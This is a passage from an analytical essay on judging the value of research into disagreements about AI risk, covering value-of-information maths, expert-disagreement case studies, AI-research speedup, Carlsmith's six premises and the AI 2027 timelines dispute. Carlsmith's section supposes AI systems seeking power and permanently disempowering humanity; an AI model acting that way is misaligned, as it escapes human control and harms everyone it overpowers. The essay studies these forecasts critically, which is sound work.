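| The lowest rival bid | 27/96 |
| Both | 29/96 |

The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Knowing the rival bid lets the company decide whether to win the contract, while knowing the cost only helps it avoid bids that would lose money. Two answers together can also be worth more than the sum of their separate values, as they are here.

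No real study gives perfect information, so these figures are upper limits on what a study is worth. The company shouldn't hire accountants to investigate its costs unless they charge well under 1/96.

Howard began with a complaint about information theory, which Claude Shannon had developed to study communication. In Shannon's theory, the information in an event depends only on its probability. If losing everything in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, learning of either conveys the same amount of information. Howard argued that no theory built on probabilities alone could describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

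His complaint applies to belief-shift value of information. The formula in the previous section, which information theorists call the mutual information between the crux event and the catastrophe, contains no actions or costs. Rosenberg and colleagues present the measure as a way to understand why people believe what they do and what would change their minds. It suits that purpose, but choosing what to research is a different one.

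### A large disagreement with no research value

Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and a safeguard would remove the risk. A sceptic puts the risk at 1%, and a concerned person puts it at 25%. Each finds a different question informative, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to their own question will be yes. A yes would lower the concerned person's estimate of the risk.

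| | Sceptic | Concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| Risk today | 1% | 25% |
| Risk after "yes" | 3.37% | 6.2% |
| Risk after "no" | 0.41% | 29.7% |
| Belief-shift value, as a share of a perfect question's | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| Decision value if the safeguard costs 2 | 0.274 | 0 |
| Decision value if the safeguard costs 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision value if the safeguard costs 10 | 0 | 0.76 |

The probabilities come from Rosenberg and colleagues, who used them to show roughly how informative the better questions in their study were. The costs are invented.

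If the safeguard costs 2, the sceptic wouldn't buy it today, because she expects to lose only 1 without it. After a yes, her expected loss without it would be 3.37, so buying it would save her 1.37. There is a 20% chance of a yes, so her question is worth 0.2 × 1.37 = 0.274 to her. The concerned person would buy the safeguard today and after either answer, so his question is worth nothing to him.

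If the safeguard costs 10, the sceptic wouldn't buy it even after a yes. The concerned person would buy it today, but after a yes his expected loss without it would be only 6.2, so he would save 3.8 by not buying it. His question is therefore worth 0.2 × 3.8, or 0.76. The belief-shift scores are the same at every price because they don't include the safeguard's cost.

When the safeguard costs 5, the two people disagree by a factor of 25 and make opposite choices about buying it. Neither would pay to have their own question answered, because the answer wouldn't change their choice. The sceptic's question has value only when the safeguard costs between 0.41 and 3.37, and the concerned person's only when it costs between 6.2 and 29.7. These ranges don't overlap, so there is no price at which both would want to fund research on their own questions.

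Research on a disagreement can also have no value because everyone would do the same thing whatever it found. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response, because both were "too damn high". Someone who thinks this has no reason to fund research into which figure is right, at least for choosing that policy.

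The zeros in the table depend partly on the choice being all or nothing. Suppose people can instead buy any share x of the protection for 50x², so that each additional bit costs more than the last. The best share then equals the probability of catastrophe, so every change in the estimate changes how much they buy. An answer is worth 50 times the variance of the updated estimate, or about 0.007 for the sceptic's question and 0.44 for the concerned person's. A crux may therefore help set a safety budget even if it is worthless for deciding whether to release a model.

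Questions can also be worth more together than separately, as in Howard's example. Suppose the sceptic has a second question as strong as her first, and that the two answers are independent given whether a catastrophe will happen. Two yeses would raise her estimate to about 10.7%, just enough to justify a safeguard costing 10. At that price, each question alone is worth nothing, but the pair is worth about 0.03. A funder who ranked questions one at a time would miss the pair's value.

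A question that is no use to either side of a dispute may still be useful to someone outside it. Blake and Yael, the median pair for the METR question, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and 22.9%. A funder who thinks each is equally likely to be right puts it at 11.55%. Yael thought it more likely than Blake did that testers would report finding dangerous abilities, so the funder should trust her more if they do. The funder's estimate would then rise to about 20.7%, or fall to about 8.8% if they don't.

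Now suppose the safeguard costs 10. Blake wouldn't buy it whatever the answer, and Yael would buy it either way, so the question is worth nothing to them. The funder would buy it today but not after a negative result, which makes the question worth about 0.95. This supports the idea that outsiders gain most from a named crux. But the funder gains only if the safeguard costs between about 8.8 and 20.7 and the decision can wait for the answer. A negative answer can't come before the end of 2030, so it is worth nothing to a government that has to choose in 2028.

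### Valuing research from experts' disagreements

Conservation biologists have used expert judgement to calculate decision values in a real case where the experts disagreed. In 2001, a partnership of agencies and charities began releasing captive-bred whooping cranes, an endangered species, to establish a migratory population in eastern North America. The birds survived well but hardly reproduced. By spring 2009, they had produced 41 nests with eggs. Chicks hatched in three of those nests, and one nest produced a chick that lived long enough to fly.

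Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, describe a workshop at the Wisconsin refuge where the birds nested. The experts came up with 34 explanations for the failure and kept eight. Each expert divided 40 points among the eight according to how strongly they believed each one. They also predicted how each of seven courses of action would turn out if each explanation were true. Runge and colleagues averaged the answers and combined four goals, of which breeding success counted most, into a score from 0 to 1.

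Without further research, the best action was to restore the meadows where the birds could feed, with an expected score of 0.590. Knowing the true explanation before choosing would raise the expected score to 0.707, a gain of 0.117, or about a fifth. For each explanation, the next table shows how much higher the best action would score than restoring meadows if that explanation were true. Multiplying this difference by the explanation's weight gives the value of testing it.

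| Explanation | Experts' weight | Advantage of the best action | Value of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive birds off their nests | 29.1% | 0.216 | 0.063 |
| The refuge has too little food | 22.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Birds raised by costumed humans make poor parents | 11.9% | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | 0.377 | 0.038 |
| The birds are too young | 9.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Biologists collect eggs from nests that aren't abandoned | 4.4% | 0.226 | 0.010 |
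| Food is short in winter or on migration, or there and at the refuge | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |

This multiplication works because restoring meadows would remain the best action whenever a test ruled an explanation out. The experts gave food shortage at the refuge more than twice the weight of human disturbance, but testing that explanation has no value because the managers would restore the meadows anyway. Disturbance is less likely, but restoring meadows is a poor response to it.

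The same data show how much one odd judgement can change a research ranking. The experts' average predictions favoured leaving the eggs alone even if black flies were the problem, when one would expect killing the flies to be the best response. Runge and colleagues suspect that fatigue, misunderstanding or the averaging itself may have distorted some of the predictions. If this prediction was a mistake and killing the flies is the best response, the value of testing the black-fly explanation falls from 0.063 to about 0.015, and human disturbance becomes the most valuable thing to study.

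The averages also hide disagreements among the experts, which the analysis didn't examine separately. The true cause might have been one of the 26 discarded explanations, or something nobody had thought of.

Restoring the meadows was the best action, but it would have taught the managers little about which explanation was true. They would have learned more from killing flies if they could measure the results very precisely, and otherwise from leaving the eggs alone or swapping them for eggs closer to hatching. A high decision value therefore doesn't guarantee that a practical test exists, and the best test may require someone to choose a worse action for a while.

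The refuge was in a good position to use the results because its manager took part in the workshop, had the authority to act, and could change course every year. Even so, *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020) reports that in 2015, six years after the first calculation had identified what was worth learning, managers were still substantially uncertain about the cause. The paper recalculates the value of information for a revised set of explanations.

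### Earthquakes and nuclear plants

In the 1980s, two teams estimated the earthquake hazard to nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the power companies. Both teams combined experts' judgements about where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how shaking weakens with distance. From these they calculated how likely shaking of a given strength was in any year. The teams' results differed substantially, as *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS- update and the 1998-TIP* recounts.

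Unlike most disputes about AI, this one got a thorough investigation. *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States*, by Bernreuter, Mensing and Savy, compares the studies in 289 pages. The teams had consulted some of the same experts, and the values those experts supplied broadly overlapped. The teams differed more in how they treated uncertainty about which models were right.

In a technical standard, the Department of Energy (1992) identified problems on both sides. EPRI had held a workshop and then selected three models of how shaking weakens with distance, a choice that may have understated the uncertainty. Livermore had taken input from several experts, and one of them, identified as AE5, could dominate the upper end of its results.

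A made-up example shows how one expert can do this. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at one in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000. The median is one in 100,000, but the average is about one in 4,800, or 21 times higher, almost entirely because of the fifth expert. A second team that consulted only the other four would get a very different average, even though it agreed with most of the first team's experts.

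After the investigators had traced the disagreement to a few inputs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly paid for a study of why the results differed, though more research on how the ground shakes might have seemed the natural next step. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which led the study, concluded that such differences commonly came from process rather than from technical disagreement, according to *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, a summary of its work. A National Academies review explains that competent specialists had reached seriously different results because they derived their inputs in different ways.

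*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee's full report, therefore concentrates on how to consult experts and combine their judgements. It separates the role of proposing a model from the role of evaluating everyone's models, so that a study doesn't simply average the views of competing advocates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that many hazard studies used this framework over the following 15 years.

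One of them led to a single model for the central and eastern United States. The project followed the committee's process from April 2008 to December 2011, according to PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities*. The same three organisations issued the model on 31 January 2012, replacing models from the late 1980s, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Seismic Study to Aid Some Nuclear Plants' Hazard Reviews* (2012) reported. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked plants to use the new model in reassessing their hazards.

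This is fairly good evidence that locating a disagreement can direct effort to the right place. But the effort went into the method of consulting experts, and the teams' inputs differed partly because of how they had been obtained. A funder who had looked only at those inputs might have paid for the wrong research.

The joint model includes a range of technical interpretations, so the organisations could agree to use it without every expert agreeing on the science. But it covers where earthquakes start and how often they happen, while AE5's disputed input concerned how the ground shakes, so the model's adoption doesn't show that the dispute over ground motion ended. The process took more than 20 years, and most of the conditions for success were unusual, since a regulator could tell plants what to do and both sides were willing to pay for a common investigation.

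### Whether AI research can speed itself up

A dispute about AI has followed a similar path, with less success so far. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, companies could run very large numbers of them, and each improvement might make the next one faster. Some people expect AI abilities to explode as a result, within months or a few years. Others expect a shortage of computing power, or *compute*, to prevent this, because research experiments also need chips.

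Both sides can express much of this disagreement in one parameter, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. It describes how easily one can take the place of the other. A standard formula for research output is

Y = [½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is compute, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity. Giving both inputs equal weight is a simplification. Suppose K stays fixed at 1 while AI systems multiply L. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling as L grows, because the term with L shrinks towards zero. If σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling.

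| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 2.58 | 35 times | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the pace of research. At 0.9 there is still a ceiling, but it is so high that it might not matter for a long time. A government deciding whether ordinary legislation would be fast enough could reasonably choose differently in these two cases, so knowing the elasticity would probably help it decide.

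In 2025, Tom Davidson argued that a shortage of compute was unlikely to stop such an acceleration at the start, though it could slow progress later. One of his reasons was that researchers with plenty of labour and little compute could design smaller and better experiments. If so, estimates from other industries, where labour is often a poor substitute for capital and vice versa, may be a bad guide.

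Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu then tried to measure the elasticity, also in 2025, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two models. Their baseline model gave 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the size of leading AI systems, and it gave −0.10. Elasticities in this formula can't be negative, so the natural reading is that the true value is near zero and labour can hardly replace compute.

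These estimates didn't narrow the dispute. Someone who expects an explosion can cite the first model, someone who doesn't can cite the second, and each has a reason to prefer the model they cite. The disagreement moved from the value of the elasticity to which quantities the formula should contain.

Still, the new question is easier to study than the old one. The two models differ over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to run them at close to the scale of the leading systems. A company could test this by giving some research teams plenty of staff but little compute, then checking whether their discoveries still work in much larger models. Whitfill and Wu's result is a reason to fund that experiment rather than spend much on further estimates from the same kind of company data.

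Even if the experiment succeeded, its results would have to be extrapolated. The data describe human researchers at a handful of companies where labour and compute both grew, but the forecast is about AI labour that might grow a hundredfold while compute barely changes. σ values of 0.8 and 0.9 fit the past about equally well, yet their ceilings differ by a factor of 32. People could therefore agree on the specification and the data and still disagree about whether an explosion is likely.

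### Whether stated cruxes are the real ones

All these calculations start from what people say would change their minds, and people may be wrong about that. The adversarial collaboration gave some reason for doubt, because its concerned group reported quite different conditional estimates for the short and long versions of the question about AI killing people.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a similar task, predicting which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree on. The main test used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament. A model read scouting reports on both teams and listed the likely cruxes. It also made nine separate forecasts of each game from those reports, and the researchers compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions they disagreed on.

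The two lists had little in common. For one game, the model predicted that a crux would be whether free throws decided the result, but a crux that emerged from its forecasts was whether one of the teams had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The researchers grouped questions with the same meaning and found that 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels at random.

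The random figure shows how much the lists would overlap if both drew on the same pool of questions, so a result below it means that the lists were largely about different things, not that the model was choosing badly on purpose. Asking the model for more specific questions reduced the gap between the two figures by about a third but didn't increase the overlap. The overlap was also below the random figure in 15 forecasts of world events, at 39.9% against 70.9%, though there the model had made its list without seeing the web searches used in the forecasts.

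The study has limits even as evidence about models. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so they can't tell whether the model missed questions that would have changed its forecast or only minor details. Two forecasts may differ on how many turnovers a team forced, even if neither depends on that number. The researchers also used mostly small models and relied on a single automated system to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. They mention a separate benchmark, CruxBench, which scores a named crux by how far its resolution moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random.

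None of this is direct evidence about people, who have lasting beliefs and can remember what changed their minds before. But researchers could use a similar method to check the cruxes people name. They could ask several sceptics to write out their reasoning independently, find the facts on which those accounts differ, and compare those facts with the cruxes the sceptics named. Koçak and colleagues did something close to the first half of this when they analysed podcast arguments, because they looked for disagreements in what people said instead of asking them where they disagree.

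A stronger check is to wait for an answer and see whether people respond as they predicted. If the METR question resolves as yes, Yael should raise her estimate of catastrophe to about 30.5%, allowing for whatever else she has learned by then. If she doesn't, the question probably wasn't the crux she thought it was, and research to settle it will have helped less with the dispute than the question's score suggested.

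## Does a named crux make a position easier to criticise?

If the reasoning behind an estimate is written down, a critic can find some faults without new data, such as contradictory premises or arithmetic mistakes. Someone who says only that the risk of catastrophe is 5% leaves others little to do except agree or disagree. If she gives six premises and a probability for each, a critic can attack one premise, check whether they are consistent with each other, and recalculate the total after correcting any mistake.

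The argument goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934) that no number of observations can prove a universal law but one counterexample can refute it. In his view, scientists learn by stating theories that could turn out to be false and then trying hard to refute them. He later extended this view to rational discussion in general. His logic fits AI forecasts only loosely, because no single outcome refutes a probability of 5%, but a critic can still show that a premise is false or that two numbers are inconsistent.

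Criticising a position can be worthwhile even if nobody converges. Popper thought that people with very different outlooks could have a fruitful discussion without agreeing, because each might learn new arguments and see weaknesses in their own. Suppose A in the three-step example notices an arithmetic mistake and corrects the total from 20% to 30%. B's total stays at 0.12%, so the ratio between them rises from 167 to 250. The correction improves A's argument even though it moves the two totals further apart.

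### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out to give critics specific claims to dispute. He wrote that he mainly hoped to make debate productive, and cared less about any specific number. He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He argues from such systems to catastrophe by 2070 in six premises, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

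| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
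| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| Product | about 5% |

Critics can use these numbers to work out how much they have to dispute. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so anyone who puts the total above 50% must put every premise above 50%, including the third and fifth. Raising those two to 100% brings the total to only 32%, and raising any one of the other premises to 100% as well still leaves it below 50%. A reader who accepts the chain and thinks catastrophe more likely than not therefore disagrees with Carlsmith about at least four of his six premises. A reader who puts the risk at one in a thousand may disagree about only one, for instance by lowering the third premise from 40% to 0.8%.

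Readers can also check the numbers for consistency. To guard against framing effects, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The shorter version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and perhaps a few more. Its probability should be at least as high, but it comes to 4.55%, compared with 5.14% for the six premises. The difference is trivial, since Carlsmith rounds both figures to about 5% and admits that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood and whichever considerations he has in mind. Still, readers couldn't have found the inconsistency if he had published only the 5%.

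In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the 2021 probabilities beside the premises. Raising the first of these to 100% would bring the total to only 7.9%, so earlier arrival of powerful AI can't explain the increase by itself. If the increase came from the premises, he must have raised the third or fifth probability, or at least two of the others. He had also said that he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises, and he may have raised that allowance. Critics can't tell which judgments he changed, so the revised estimate is harder to criticise than the original.

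### What the reviewers could and couldn't criticise

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outsiders to review a draft of his report. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects twelve of these reviews, some with his replies, and sets each reviewer's probabilities beside their main objections. The reviewers included philosophers such as David Thorstad and David Wallace, as well as people who worked on AI safety. The forecasting company Good Judgment later gave nearly the same survey to 21 superforecasters.

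The common form made the reviews easy to compare, but the reviewers may not all have been answering the same question. One reader asked for the exact questions behind the table because he couldn't tell whether "timelines" referred to the year 2070. Carlsmith had conceded in the original report that people who dispute a premise may interpret it differently. He thought the overall probability of permanent disempowerment was less ambiguous than some of the steps leading to it.

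Two reviewers objected to the decomposition itself. Nate Soares was concerned that the chain presents catastrophe as requiring many conditions to hold at once, when it might be more natural to think of many separate ways to fail. Eli Lifland thought Carlsmith should have asked how people might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how they might avoid catastrophe. He worried that the existing framing pushed Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards estimates that were too low.

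A survey that asks for a probability at each step has no natural place for these objections. A reviewer can raise all six probabilities, but then a dispute about the form of the argument looks in the table like six disputes about its premises. Soares and Lifland could explain their objections only because the reviewers also wrote comments. Still, publishing the chain helped them say exactly what they would have arranged differently.

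Later researchers could also look for evidence on one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches Carlsmith's premises with its own claims, which it describes as closely related but not identical. Its claim about misalignment is that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. Carlsmith's third premise is harder to establish, because it compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system. An experiment that produced one misaligned model would support the review's claim but wouldn't settle Carlsmith's comparison. Readers can see this difference because both claims are written down.

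### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. To show that the date was plausible, they also published a forecasting model and its code. The model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

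The simpler of its two methods extends a measure from METR, the testing organisation. An AI has an 80% *time horizon* of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and runs until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set this requirement at ten years of human work, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks.

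titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the code. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, objected most strongly to a "superexponential" curve to which the forecasters had given a weight of 40% or more. Each doubling on this curve takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is therefore

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

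This can never exceed 45 months, no matter how many doublings are required. The next table compares the curve with steady growth, before the model adds any speed-up from AI help with research. It assumes 2,000 working hours per year, and the last requirement is invented.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
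| Ten years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| A million years | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, but on the faster curve the difference delays the result by only eight months. The 10% matters far more, although someone who read the published assumptions might have picked the requirement as the obvious thing to dispute. The original model included no range of uncertainty and no particular justification for the 10%.

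titotal also showed that METR's data couldn't settle which curve was right. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the 11 data points about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

The authors replied within hours, and later in more detail in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The table lists the main criticisms and the authors' replies.

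| titotal's criticism | The authors' answer |
|---|---|
| Run backwards, the model implies that AI tools have sped up research much more since 2022 than Jurkovic believes | Conceded: largely a bug, and fixing it moves the median about nine months later |
| One argument for the faster curve, about shorter delays before companies release models, supports the opposite conclusion | Conceded, and withdrawn |
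| A graph that the authors had shared publicly didn't come from the model | Conceded |
| The "exponential" case also speeds up, because the model adds AI's help with research to every case | Conceded as a failure to explain |
| The second method fits a curve to results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation uses the forecasters' own dates | Conceded that the write-up was unclear, but defended adjusting the dates by judgement |
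| The faster curve has little support and too much weight | Disputed: it deserved more weight |
| The model has too many parameters for so little data | Disputed: a forecast should include a best guess for each important factor |

titotal had to make a correction too. The original post called it a falsehood that the write-up left out the forecasters' own dates for RE-Bench. They were in a table that titotal had missed, and titotal apologised while maintaining that the explanation was misleading.

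The faster curve remained in dispute. The main argument given for it is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which it couldn't reach at a finite level of computing power and efficiency unless the horizon grew faster than exponentially. Another is that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress should get easier as tasks get longer. These are reasons to expect growth to speed up at some point, but they don't show that it had already begun to do so in 2025 or that each doubling would take 10% less time. Lifland says he is still highly uncertain about the shape of the curve.

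titotal had also pointed out that the curve reaches infinity on the same date if today's horizon is 15 nanoseconds. The authors answered that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If AI were that much weaker, they would expect the current doubling time to be longer as well. That's a reasonable defence, but it also means that two inputs which looked independent are linked, and the original description hadn't explained this.

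The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting all the faults they had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 on the simpler method. His probability for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. In his first reply, Lifland had written that the critique wouldn't move the overall median significantly, but he later edited it to say it might.

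Criticism of this kind can also make forecasts more alarming. The project's response mentions an earlier model by Tom Davidson in which some key parameters seem to have been badly wrong. Correcting them brought its median date for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030.

### Later revisions

Some changes in the forecasts had causes other than criticism. Zvi says in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead responded to news reports about their revisions by publishing *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which gives a history of how their estimates had changed.

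The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) then moved the medians earlier again, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These dates are for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 dates for a superhuman coder.

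The update gives reasons for the change. METR had revised its measurements, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need a three-year horizon, but he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project's next update shortened the timelines slightly further.

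FutureSearch, whose forecasters had made their own, later estimate for *AI 2027*, describes the authors as drifting towards its position during 2025 and then moving sharply back in early 2026. New data moved the dates, and none of the reasons given in April revives the argument that the authors had withdrawn. The model is still better with the bug removed, even though the criticism would have worked for only about nine months if convergence were the measure of success.

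When a reader asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed, Lifland answered on the AI Futures Project's blog by changing Kokotajlo's inputs one at a time.

| Kokotajlo's model with | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| His own median inputs | June 2028 |
| Lifland's doubling time, 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| Lifland's required horizon as well, 125 years instead of one | December 2029 |
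| *Lifland's own median inputs, for comparison* | *November 2029* |

Two inputs account for nearly all of the gap between Lifland and Kokotajlo in the model. Lifland thinks they differ on the required horizon partly because Kokotajlo would accept a less reliable system and partly because they count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. A critic could question either point.

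### Ways to escape criticism

An author who loses an argument about one premise can keep the conclusion by changing another. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that a failed prediction shows only that something in a group of assumptions is wrong, so a scientist can choose which one to give up. Kokotajlo's revised requirement could look like a case of this, because nobody has measured how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and he changed the number in the same direction as the rest of the update.

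Popper held that scientists may adjust a theory to save it only if the change exposes it to new tests. The lower requirement meets this condition because it implies that companies will be close to replacing their programmers when METR's 80% horizon reaches about a year, which could turn out to be wrong. A critic can also put the old number back. Lifland's figures suggest that this would delay Kokotajlo's date by roughly three to seven months, leaving most of the shift of about a year and a half. A critic can't make a similar calculation for Carlsmith's increase because he didn't explain it.

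Forecasters can protect themselves by estimating an input before they see its effect on the result. Lifland did this when he judged how much easier each doubling becomes. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. He kept a median of 8% for the next model, partly because 30% fitted past data badly. The 30% estimate would have given him an excuse to choose a higher number if he had wanted an early date.

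A conclusion can also rest on grounds outside the model. Lifland suspects that his biggest remaining difference with Kokotajlo is a "pure vibes-level difference" about how far coding agents will progress, and neither of the two inputs in the table reflects it. In his first reply to titotal, he defended the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". That phrase fits 55% and 30% equally well, so the correction could nearly halve the probability without changing the conclusion.

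Criticism can still establish how much support the model gives. Gregory Lewis, commenting on titotal's post, said its point was that the model shouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already believe in the scenario. That would be a useful finding even if Lifland and Kokotajlo had other good reasons for their view. The AI Futures Project replies that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. If so, forecasters should publish the model's output and their final estimate separately, and explain any difference. The original *AI 2027* forecast included a separate "all things considered" estimate, but titotal left it out of the critique because the authors had given no further information about it.

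Stated numbers may also distract critics from the structure that combines them. *The practical value of flawed models*, a blog post about the dispute, gives an example. Its author had tried the published code and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, but hadn't noticed how strange the curve was or found several of the other faults. An interactive model with a slider for each input encourages critics to change the inputs rather than examine the structure.

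titotal did criticise the structure, which shows that explicit numbers don't prevent it. But titotal found most of the faults by reading the code and comparing it with the written description, and a list of cruxes wouldn't have been enough. The work took a good deal of spare time and produced a critique almost as long as the original write-up. When Lifland released a more complicated version with many unexplained equations, titotal declined to examine them. Past some point, adding parameters makes a position harder to criticise, because fewer people are willing to check it.

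The best way to criticise a model's structure is often to build a rival model. In February 2026, METR published one by Thomas Kwa, who reduced the AI Futures Project's later model to eight parameters. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Readers can now ask anyone who thinks the larger model's extra parameters matter what those parameters add. Reviewers of an argument like Carlsmith's could likewise list their own premises before assigning probabilities to his.

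Some criticism leads to no improvement even when everyone accepts it. A reader of the April update objected that no company will ever have to choose between laying off all its programmers and giving up AI, so two people who disagreed about whether the milestone had been reached would have no way to settle it. The project acknowledged the weakness and asked for a better idea, since the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, which an outsider with access to the accounts could check.

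### A record of corrections

To judge whether criticism has worked, an outsider needs dated versions of the argument, the objections to each version, and the effect of each correction on its own. The separate effects matter because changes made together can cancel out. For example, fixing a bug could move a predicted date two years later, and giving more weight to a faster curve could return it to the original date.

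*AI 2027* has published a good part of such a record. It reported separately the nine-month effect of the bug that titotal found and the 27-month effect of all the corrections together. It has also revised the same input in both directions, raising the median doubling time from 4.5 months in the original model to at least 5.5 in late 2025, then lowering it to 4 or 4.5 in April 2026. People who were only defending a date would be unlikely to publish these changes.

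Corrections reduce the mistakes in an argument, but a forecast with no mistakes in its reasoning can still be wrong. Checking whether the model has become more accurate requires comparing each dated version's predictions with what happened, starting with the time horizons that METR measures. Carlsmith's premises extend to 2070, and most of them have no such early test. He could at least add a second column of probabilities to show which estimates changed between 2021 and 2022, and explain why.

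## The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

*False precision* means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence allows. Critics of AI risk estimates use the term for three complaints. Some say nobody has any basis for the numbers. Others accept that experts know something but think a single probability is the wrong way to express it. The third complaint is that where a disagreement appears depends on how someone chose to divide the model into parts.

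### Whether the numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI. One is to count past cases, as car insurers do with accidents among similar drivers. Extinction from AI has no such *reference class*. People have suggested the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

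Another way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend only by pointing to a good record on other questions.

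Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that such a record would not help with rare events. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common. F always reports the true probability, and so does G, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that. G would therefore exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold.

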